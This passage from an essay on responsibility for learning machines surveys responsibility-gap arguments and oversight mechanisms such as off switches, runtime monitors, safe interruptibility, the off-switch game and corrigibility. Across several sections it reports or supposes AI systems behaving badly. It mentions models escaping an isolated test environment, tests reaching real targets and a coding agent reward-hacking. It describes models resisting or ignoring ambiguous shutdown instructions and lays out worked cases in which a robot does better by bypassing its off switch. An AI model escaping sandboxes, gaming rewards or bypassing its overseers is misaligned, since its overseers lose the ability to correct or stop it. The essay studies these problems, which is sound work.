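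The preference for move B is a good test of this. It followed from the factors and the weight-adjustment rule that the programmer supplied, and from the games played. In that sense somebody put it in, but nobody had worked it out beforehand. Turing had made a similar point in 1950 against the idea that machines can never surprise us, arguing that people who know some facts do not automatically know everything that follows from them.

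Samuel's argument shows that surprising behaviour is no evidence that a machine has a will of its own. It also gives a reason to look for responsibility among the people who chose the goal. But it does not show that those people can stop the machine in time, even if the machine does exactly what its owner ordered, as the bottle factory does.

Wiener also concluded that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, but his argument does not support this. His evidence was that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman owners. Slaves had wishes of their own before anyone enslaved them, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would. Samuel's objection is strong here. The warning about switches still holds, because it does not depend on the machine wanting anything.

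Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines are those of human stupidity in material form.

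Twenty years without a catastrophe was some evidence for Samuel's view. But as Samuel himself noted, people had mainly used computers to store and process information, which hardly tested a warning about learning machines that act faster than people can follow. He also thought Wiener would have worried more if he had foreseen the chips of 1981.

The incidents at Anthropic fit Wiener's account better. The staff had plenty of time to end the tests but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to.

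### Matthias's argument, premise by premise

Matthias asks who is responsible when such a machine does harm. He argues that an operating manual ordinarily transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual, since everybody knows that candles burn. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is therefore responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

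No manual can list what a learning machine will do, since that depends on what it meets after the sale. Matthias's argument then runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
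3. So neither has enough control over what it does.
4. So it is not fair to hold either of them responsible for the harm it causes.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do their work.
6. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

He supports the third step with a history of programming, in which the programmer gives up a little more control with each technique.

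| What the programmer makes | What the programmer gives up |
|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Nothing |
| Expert system | The order in which the program applies its rules |
| Neural network | A readable record of what the program has learned |
| System that learns in use | A finished product to test |
| Genetic programming | Writing the program |
| Autonomous agent | Being close enough to notice a fault in time |

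According to Matthias, the programmer eventually changes from a coder into a creator of "software organisms". He adds that some of the control the programmer loses passes to the machine's surroundings, including all its users, whose influence nobody can predict.

Everything in the right-hand column is a real loss, but the programmer still chooses what to reward, what limits to impose and whether to release the result. Matthias's own example of a network that detects lung cancer shows how much these choices can matter. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. Suppose one setting misses 1 cancer in 100 and gives false alarms to 5 healthy people in 100, while a stricter setting misses 10 cancers in 100 but gives false alarms to only 1 healthy person in 100. Among 10,000 healthy people, the first setting produces about 500 false alarms and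 the second about 100.

Nobody can predict which 500 people will get a false alarm. Matthias is therefore right that a statistical guarantee does not settle who is responsible for a particular error, if only someone who could have foreseen that error can be responsible for it. But the programmer chose a setting that produces about 500 false alarms rather than 100. Any of the 500 could reasonably ask why, and the programmer could answer that the setting detects cancer in nine more of every hundred patients who have it.

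Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame for the false alarms as long as everyone knows the system's limits beforehand. That seems right, but because the programmer made a defensible choice, not because the programmer had no control. Matthias partly concedes this in his footnotes. He allows that a lift manufacturer may be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, and says that society decides to accept a risky technology when its benefits outweigh its risks.

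### Liability without control

Other philosophers dispute the first premise. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accept that moral blame usually requires control, but argue that Matthias extends this requirement too far, to every kind of responsibility. (Matthias says in a footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together.) The law often makes people pay for harm they did not control. Parents may have to pay for damage their children do, and factory owners for damage their workers do. Manufacturers may be liable simply because they profit from a product, on the old principle that whoever takes the benefits should bear the burdens.

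Courts can use the same approach for learning robots, without having to find the person whose decision led to the harm. Society has to decide which kinds of damage it will tolerate and how to share the cost of compensation. Marino and Tamburrini admit that adapting the law will be difficult, because the makers and users of robots that learn, plan and act on their own will face situations nobody has met before.

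More recently, *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes assigning responsibility mainly based on the control people had earlier and the personal benefits they expected. For the lift, this points to the manufacturer and the building's owner, not to a passenger whose daily habits helped train it.

Johnson, a philosopher of technology, describes a related argument by Nagenborg and colleagues that engineers are responsible for the machines they create as part of their profession, whether or not they can control them.

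These replies show that victims can be compensated, but not that anyone has control, so they do not answer step 3 of the argument against delegation. If a learned system kills a patient, a payment to the family does not mean that a doctor could have prevented the death. Liability can improve control indirectly by giving manufacturers a reason to test more and build in limits. But it has less effect on a company that can easily afford the damages, and it does not penalize risky conduct that happens to cause no provable harm.

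Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that the concept of a responsibility gap is incoherent and draws attention away from gaps in control. Even if the concept is coherent, they are right to put control first when the stakes are high, because being able to prevent a disaster is much more useful than knowing whom to blame for it.

### Designing a system that changes itself

Matthias's third step looks most plausible for a machine that rewrites its own program. The philosophers Floridi and Sanders had suggested that such machines are or may soon be moral agents. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) reply by distinguishing the user's view of a machine from the designer's. In their model, a table controls the machine's behaviour, and this table may be fixed, partly modifiable or fully modifiable.

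A lift's designer knows that it waits on floor 34 because a table sets where idle lifts should park, though to a passenger the lift may seem to have made a decision. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold the designer fully responsible for the lift's behaviour if the table is fixed, and still strongly responsible if the machine can change the whole table. A natural reason is that somebody decided to let the machine change it, and could have kept some entries fixed.

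This is convincing while the original designer remains in charge, but less so when other people alter the system. Anyone can download Qwen3-32B and train it further, and its makers don't control the changes or how the model is used. They did choose to publish the weights, and they could foresee in general terms that some people would misuse them. But it would be unfair to hold them as responsible for what a modified version does as the person who modified it.

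*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that responsibility follows unbroken chains of human intention, and that people bear more of it the more specifically they intended the output. A user who asks a chatbot for a forged letter intends almost everything about the letter, so the user bears more responsibility for it than the company that trained the chatbot to be helpful, which intended very little about any one sentence. Unexpected behaviour does not break the chain, because a system that pursues a goal in a way nobody foresaw is still pursuing a goal that somebody specified. Responsibility for reward hacking therefore traces back to whoever chose the reward.

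This is close to Samuel's position and has the same weakness. Tracing behaviour back to human intentions shows where it came from, but not that anyone could have foreseen or stopped it. Responsibility for the reward is also a matter of degree. It would have been harsh to blame Cursor's team for not expecting Composer's first deliberately invalid command, but fair to blame them if they had noticed the behaviour and left the reward unchanged.

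*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". It argues that people see a gap because they assign part of the responsibility to the machine, and a machine built only to optimise cannot bear any. On its account, designers remain responsible for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking its outputs. That division matches the design, the use and the single act quite well. But a machine's inability to bear responsibility does not show that some person bears it, and Matthias claims that nobody does. Giving an operator the duty to check an output does not give them control if they have two seconds to do it or lack the knowledge to judge it.

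### Whether anyone has to accept the gap

Matthias's fifth premise is that society will not do without learning machines. Johnson (2014) objects in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that this premise treats technology as if it developed by itself. Funders, engineers, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence what people build. A machine that nobody understands or controls will come into use only if many people decide to create, release and accept it.

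Deciding to accept such a machine would also be separate from deciding that nobody answers for it. Johnson understands responsibility here as accountability, a relationship in which someone owes others an explanation of their conduct and may face consequences. People create these relationships through laws, professional codes and shared expectations, so a society could use learning lifts and still require the manufacturer to explain every serious failure. Johnson sees good reason for this requirement, because it keeps pressure on developers to make their products safe. If a responsibility gap appears, it will result from human choices, not from the technology's complexity.

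I find the separation of the two decisions persuasive, but "human choices" is a broad term. A choice that emerges from hundreds of companies and agencies may be one that none of them could have changed alone. Declining a technology can also do harm. Without Matthias's cancer network, for example, some patients might get no diagnosis. That harm explains why people might knowingly accept a machine they cannot supervise, though it does not make the network inevitable.

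### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to define it. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to control what happens.

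Their definition builds on a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. The process behind the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in danger outside and recognise a strong reason to help, yet be unable to go out, so their behaviour does not respond to that reason. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of their own way of deciding, and cannot blame it for the outcome.

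Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to people acting through machines. They propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

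Whether a system tracks something depends on what it would do if things were different. One image classifier was trained to tell wolves from huskies but learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Suppose 95 of 100 wolf photographs and 5 of 100 husky photographs contain snow. The classifier then gets 95 per cent right, but it doesn't track the difference between the animals, because it calls every husky in the snow a wolf.

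Under tracing, the decision that makes someone responsible can come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. A pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will allow the right response in an emergency. If the pilot did so and the design still made that response impossible, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

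Matthias's lift fails the tracking condition because its software minimises average waiting time and does not respond when one person has been stranded for half an hour, which anyone running the building would consider a reason to send a lift. The five-minute rule would fix this without making the lift easier to predict. The tracing condition would also require somebody at the manufacturer or in the building to know that the lift can strand people and to accept responsibility for dealing with it.

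So a system can be under meaningful human control even though nobody can predict its individual acts. This is the best reply to step 3, because it explains what control consists of when such prediction is impossible. Designers still need some prediction, because to show that a system tracks the right reasons, they need evidence about how it would behave in situations that have not yet arisen. The snow classifier, for example, would pass any test in which all the wolves stood in snow and all the huskies on grass, while relying on the snow.

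Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system need not respond perfectly, and that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. They add that meaningful human control does not make a system good, since the reasons it tracks may be those of people with bad aims. In later work with Mecacci, Santoni de Sio argues that some systems may not be under such control at all, including systems that reprogram themselves in ways nobody can show to be responsive, and systems in settings as hard to interpret as a modern battlefield.

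### Several gaps and several people

That later work, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divides Matthias's problem into four.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it is fair to blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their decision to the people it affects | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis made with AI |
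| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | A welfare agency that relies on a contractor's secret software |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to fulfil it | Managers who consider only a system's technical benefits |

Matthias wrote about the difficulty of assigning responsibility for what learning systems do. This difficulty is not entirely new, because large bureaucracies have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little and for which no one was clearly to blame. Learning systems add opacity and unpredictability. Problems of responsibility, explanation and control also have different remedies. Liability law can compensate a patient without enabling the doctor to explain the diagnosis, and a tool that explains the diagnosis afterwards may not help anyone prevent the next mistake.

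In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The legal case focused on the operator on board, who could have intervened and did not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find this focus too simple. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and the state's authorities had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. The operator had some control over the car at the time of the crash, Uber over its design and use, and Arizona over whether the tests could happen there. Several parties could therefore be held responsible, and there is a risk that the blame falls on the operator, who had the least control over how the tests were set up.

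*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence from Noh that laypeople divide responsibility for a harm among the humans and AI systems involved. This suggests that people can assign responsibility even when there is no single culprit, though it does not show that they divide it fairly.

Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think society can live with some gaps in culpability. People accept that bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller would accept learned systems too, if using them reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person involved, and if the tolerated failure rate is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody yet knows what standard of reasonable care should apply to systems whose behaviour emerges from many contributors and is hard to predict. They also don't want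 engineers to set that standard alone. Courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions, partly because a profession may favour its own interests.

All these replies depend on somebody still deciding how a system is used. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents for which this is not true. An agent may continue to operate after its owner dies, or people may hide their control of it behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks. Its designers may have given up control when they released it, without anyone else taking control of its use. Someone might still be to blame for releasing it, but that would not stop it. For such an agent, step 3 would be true of the act, the design and the use, unless somebody could still cut off its access to money, networks or computers.

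## Mechanisms that interfere with a running system

The best reply to the argument against delegation is that people can prevent harm if they recognise a dangerous situation and have a reliable way out of it. They don't have to predict the individual actions that led to it. For example, a driver can stop a car without knowing where it was going, and a circuit breaker cuts the power when the current gets too high, even if the person who installed it couldn't predict which appliance would fail.

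Some American F-16 fighters carry software that takes over when the plane is about to hit the ground. It compares the plane's path with a map of the terrain and calculates the last moment when a standard recovery (roll upright, then pull up hard) would still succeed. If the pilot has not acted by then, the software flies the recovery. The pilot's brain is a black box to the software's designers, but the software works without predicting what a disoriented or unconscious pilot will do next. The US Air Force credits the software with saving more than ten pilots.

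The recovery would work just as well if a neural network were flying the plane. So step 3 of the argument, which infers "not controlled" from "unpredictable", fails wherever someone can build a mechanism like this one. How often that is possible depends on the mechanism, its operators and sometimes the learned system itself.

### Five kinds of mechanism

People can use an off switch without understanding the system, but stopping has to be safe. A lift can stop at the next floor, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Halting an agent halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new bank may cause more problems than letting it finish.

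A system with a human veto either waits for a person to approve each action or goes ahead unless a person objects in time. If the reviewer doesn't respond, every action is blocked under the first arrangement and allowed under the second. Both arrangements take up reviewers' attention. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case gets through 240 in an eight-hour day, so a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day needs 42 reviewers or a way to choose which cases to review. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to apply human oversight if there is not enough of it for every case.

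A filter checks each proposed action against written rules. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan designed one for armed robots in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). Their governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one mission rule requires it. It then looks for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to civilians. In one simulated mission, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor refuses the attack because the site is protected.

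Anyone can read such rules, and designers can prove things about them. But the rules apply to descriptions of the world, which a learned system may supply. If an image classifier mistakes 2 ambulances in 100 for army trucks, a flawless rule against attacking ambulances will not protect those two.

A monitor can also hand control to a simpler program. Sha proposed this design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. The monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the older control laws of the 747.

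Suppose a neural network flies a drone straight at a fence at its top speed of 10 metres a second. The simple controller can slow the drone by 5 metres a second every second, so it needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the monitor takes up to 0.3 seconds to react, the drone covers up to another 3 metres, so the monitor must take over at least 13 metres from the fence. This calculation depends only on the drone's speed and braking and the monitor's delay, so it would hold even if the network's outputs were random. The drawback is that the drone can never get close to the fence at full speed, even when the network would have turned away in time.

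Aircraft designers are starting to use this approach with learned controllers. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers the use of run-time monitors to keep complex aircraft functions within safe bounds. The X-62A, a modified F-16, has flown practice dogfights under machine-learned control with safety pilots on board. DARPA, the American defence research agency, reported in 2024 that the pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the controllers, but it provides little evidence of how well a handover in an emergency would have gone.

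Simplex is harder to apply to a language model that carries out tasks on the internet, because nobody has an equation for which of the model's mistakes, such as sending a bad email, a company can recover from. For a drone, engineers can calculate the region from which it can still stop.

Finally, designers can limit what a system can reach. An agent whose payment card has a £500 limit cannot spend more than that, whatever its reasoning, and nobody has to notice a mistake for the limit to work. But the limit has to be in place and has to hold. Anthropic's supposedly sealed tests were connected to the internet, and OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that really was isolated.

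Yampolskiy groups restricted environments, off switches and tripwires together as "capability control", which limits the harm a system can do. The alternative, "motivational control", means designing the system so that it does not aim at harm. He reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure against a superintelligence. That may well be right, but most systems that hospitals, airlines and companies want to use are not superintelligent, and a limit on the payments such a system can make may remain adequate for as long as it runs.

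### What has to go right

An off switch, a veto or a monitor prevents harm only if all of the following are true:

1. Somebody, or some piece of software, notices that something is wrong.
2. They understand it well enough to know that interrupting will help.
3. They act before the harm is done.
4. The channel works, so that the command reaches the system and takes effect.
5. The operator is willing to act, even though stopping may be expensive and the alarm may be false.
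6. The system has not learned to avoid the interruption.

Wiener's warning about switches concerned information and time, which the first three conditions here cover. The technician steering a Mars rover fails the third condition. Anthropic's staff failed the first because they did not know that their tests had reached real targets.

If each of the six conditions holds in 95 per cent of the emergencies in which the earlier ones hold, the mechanism works in 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, of emergencies. A designer who has tested only the button, and found that it works 9,999 times in 10,000, has measured only the fourth condition and could badly overestimate how often the mechanism works. A second safeguard helps, but if the same circumstance can defeat both, it helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

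Software can meet the first three conditions when the danger is easy to measure, such as the distance to a fence. When judging the danger takes knowledge of the world, designers usually rely on a person.

### How well people supervise machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output at the expense of other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted gauges the students knew to be reliable, they followed the aid about 65 per cent of the time.

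Experience only partly protects people from following an AI system's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with category suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

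The effect is sometimes smaller. *Automation Bias* (2012), a review of medical studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, found that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent on average. So a designer cannot assume that human reviewers will catch a standard share of errors. That share has to be measured with the same people, workload and time limits as in actual use.

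Supervising a system can also become harder as the system makes fewer errors. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who checks 240 a day will see an error about once every 42 working days. It is hard to keep checking closely after approving thousands of correct decisions in a row.

Supervisors of ordinary, rule-based software have the same problem, as two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed. In one, on 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British board of inquiry, the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and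 the battery lacked a communications link that would have given it a wider view of the airspace.

On 2 April another Patriot missile destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

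The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado could have vetoed the launch, but they lacked the information to see that the classification was wrong, had little time to find out, and thought they were about to be hit. The incident is therefore a strong case against relying on a hurried human veto. It gives no particular reason to distrust learned systems, because none of the software came from training and its designers could read every rule, though it does show that a readable rule can still be a bad one.

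### Learning from interruptions

The sixth condition, that the system has not learned to avoid the interruption, matters specifically for systems that learn. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designer wanted it to fetch boxes and nobody meant the shutdowns as a punishment.

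They first treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When someone presses the button, the robot follows different instructions, such as "stop". Whether it learns to avoid being interrupted depends on the learning rule.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard rules, estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Both update the estimate for "go outside" using information from the next step, but they use different information.

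- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available outside. That is fetching a box, worth 1, whether or not anyone interrupted the robot this time. Its estimate for going outside settles at 1, and the robot keeps going out.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot really took. Half the time that was fetching, worth 1, and half the time it was the forced stop, worth 0. Its estimate settles at 0.5, and the robot stays inside.

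Sarsa needs a small repair. After an interruption, the update uses the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the button forced on it. The estimate for going outside then returns to 1. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa end up behaving as if nobody would interrupt them again.

The proof requires the designer to let the robot ignore some presses of the button, though fewer and fewer as time goes on. If people stopped the robot every time it reached a certain place, it would never find out what lies beyond and might never learn the best behaviour. Under one permitted schedule, the robot could ignore 1 press in 10 in a situation it has met 100 times, and 1 in 100 after 10,000 visits. Near a cliff, any sensible operator would rather have a button that always works, even if the robot never learns the best route along the edge.

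The proof for these two rules also assumes that the robot can reach any situation from any other, which excludes irreversible accidents. Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that learns in any computable, deterministic environment, though no real computer could run this agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies several agents learning together. Correcting each agent's own updates may not be enough in this case, because each agent also learns from how the others behave when someone interrupts them.

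Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, are as easy to repair. Developers now mostly use methods of this kind to train language models by reinforcement learning, so the theorem gives no assurance about a coding agent trained with rewards only for finishing tasks.

A system with frozen weights cannot learn from interruptions while in use unless it has some other memory, but it may not need to. Unlike a program that plays board games, which has no information about its off switch, a large language model is trained on a great deal of text about such switches, and an agent built on one may be able to work out that it cannot finish a task after someone turns it off.

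### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a system that knows about its off switch would have a reason to leave it alone. They were responding to an argument that their co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, summed up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead": almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

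In the off-switch game, a robot is built to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It has one possible action, which it can take at once, bypassing the off switch. It can also switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows the action's actual value, but the robot does not.

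- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops every harmful action.
- Deferring to a person who errs one time in five is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

The robot does best by deferring, even to the person who makes mistakes. Now suppose the robot assigns the good outcome a higher probability, 0.95.

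| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

Deferring to the perfect judge is still best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with this goal never loses by deferring to a person who always judges correctly, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the fallible judge now does more harm than good. Wrongly blocking good actions loses 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.9 on average, while stopping bad ones prevents an average loss of only 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch. With this judge, bypassing becomes the better choice once the robot is more than about 89 per cent sure that the action is good.

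Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But the 0.95 is the robot's own estimate. If the true figure is 0.6, the robot's overconfidence gives the person −2 instead of 3.2. Anthropic found a similar error in its models, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A person who could have corrected such an error can't do so once the system has bypassed them.

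Automation bias also reduces the value of deferring to a person. If the person allows every good action, but also allows 65 per cent of the bad ones because the machine proposed them, deferring in the first case is worth 6 − 0.65 × 8 = 0.8, which is barely better than leaving the robot switched off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

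σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its true value, and E[π′] is the average of π′ over the robot's belief. P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person's decisions did not depend on the action's value, π′ would be zero, the switch would give the robot no information, and only the second term, a loss, would remain. Deferring becomes more attractive as the robot becomes less certain of the action's value and the person's judgement becomes more sensitive to it.

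Making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want would leave it unable to choose a sensible action to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They conclude that designers should represent the real uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not much use.

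### Where the theorem stops holding

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to cover any belief the robot has and any pattern of human error, so the approach does not depend on assuming bell curves. Other assumptions have turned out to matter more.

One assumption is that asking does not lower the payoff. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results need this assumption. In the second row of the table, a perfect judge adds only 9.5 − 8.5 = 1 to the payoff. If waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by more than 1, the robot does better by not asking, however good the judge is.

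Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In their example, an assistant has to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, while the assistant knows only which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
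|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code the assistant has. The user refuses on version 1.0, where running the code would average −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it would average +2. The overall average is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, but now knows that a question means new code. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an assistant that shares the exact goal of its perfectly rational user should sometimes bypass that user.

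If the assistant could tell the user which code it has, the user could make the right choice every time, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant could always defer. This requires the assistant to pass on all the relevant information it has. Garber and colleagues found that giving the user somewhat more information, or allowing a limited amount of communication, sometimes makes it best for the assistant to defer less often. Limited communication is the realistic case, because a system that has read ten million documents cannot show them all to its supervisor.

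The argument may also fail if the robot can get information from sources other than the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a robot might disable its switch, find out what the person wants in some other way, and then decide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a system might not value learning at all, and that even one that does might not be certain that deferring would teach it people's actual preferences.

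*The Veto Variable* (2026) questions whether the game describes real systems. It conjectures that they usually act on settled goals instead of being uncertain about what people want, in which case the theorem gives them no reason to defer. It acknowledges rival views. For example, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown may produce systems that remain willing to accept correction.

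### Building in acceptance of shutdown

Some researchers want systems to accept shutdown for reasons that do not depend on uncertainty. They call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or turn it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of ranked goals and proves that they are sufficient for corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. Because of the ranking, no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead starts from an ordinary goal and rewrites it so that the system neither prevents people from pressing the button nor causes them to press it. Both results describe what an agent would do if it had certain goals. Nobody can yet read a neural network's goals off its weights, so designers still face the problem of checking that training has produced those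 goals.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, and so no reason to resist being shut down early. Cullen and colleagues have trained such agents in small grid worlds, where the agents collect coins efficiently but choose at random how long to run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this makes agents much less useful. Suppose a delivery robot could deliver 2 parcels before its battery runs out, or 20 if it first stopped to recharge. An ordinary robot would recharge, but one with no preference about how long it ran would do so only half the time and deliver 11 parcels on average. The loss has no upper limit, since the longer run could be worth any amount.

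Thorstad doubts that resistance to shutdown is a serious enough problem to justify accepting this drawback. An agent may prefer to keep working while nobody objects but to stop when somebody does, because the objection suggests that something may be wrong. This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, and it has the same weaknesses, since it assumes that the agent cares what people want and treats their objection as good evidence. Thorstad is right, though, that critics who predict catastrophic resistance also need to defend their assumptions about agents' goals.

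In tests, language models have usually accepted shutdown when the instruction was clear, but some have continued a task when the instruction was missing or ambiguous.

Developers have begun to write rules that require models to accept shutdown. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The code would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to count any violation of the code as a failure (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The last requirement addresses the motive in the coffee example, because a model that broke the rules to finish a task would have failed at it. The draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

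Trainers can use such a code to decide what to reward, and testers can use it to decide what to look for. It does not stop a model the way a circuit breaker stops a current, because the model's compliance is learned and, like any learned behaviour, may fail under distribution shift. An operator who can cut the power through a channel the model cannot reach does not have to rely on that compliance.

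## What testing can show about failure rates

The other reply to the argument against delegation is that a known and sufficiently low failure rate can justify relying on a system, even if nobody can predict or stop its individual failures. Life insurers make decisions this way. An insurer cannot tell which of 100,000 customers will die this year, but if each has a 0.2 per cent chance of dying, the total will fall between about 172 and 228 in 19 years out of 20. The insurer does not need a medical explanation for any of the deaths. The calculation does assume that deaths are independent, which would not hold in an epidemic.

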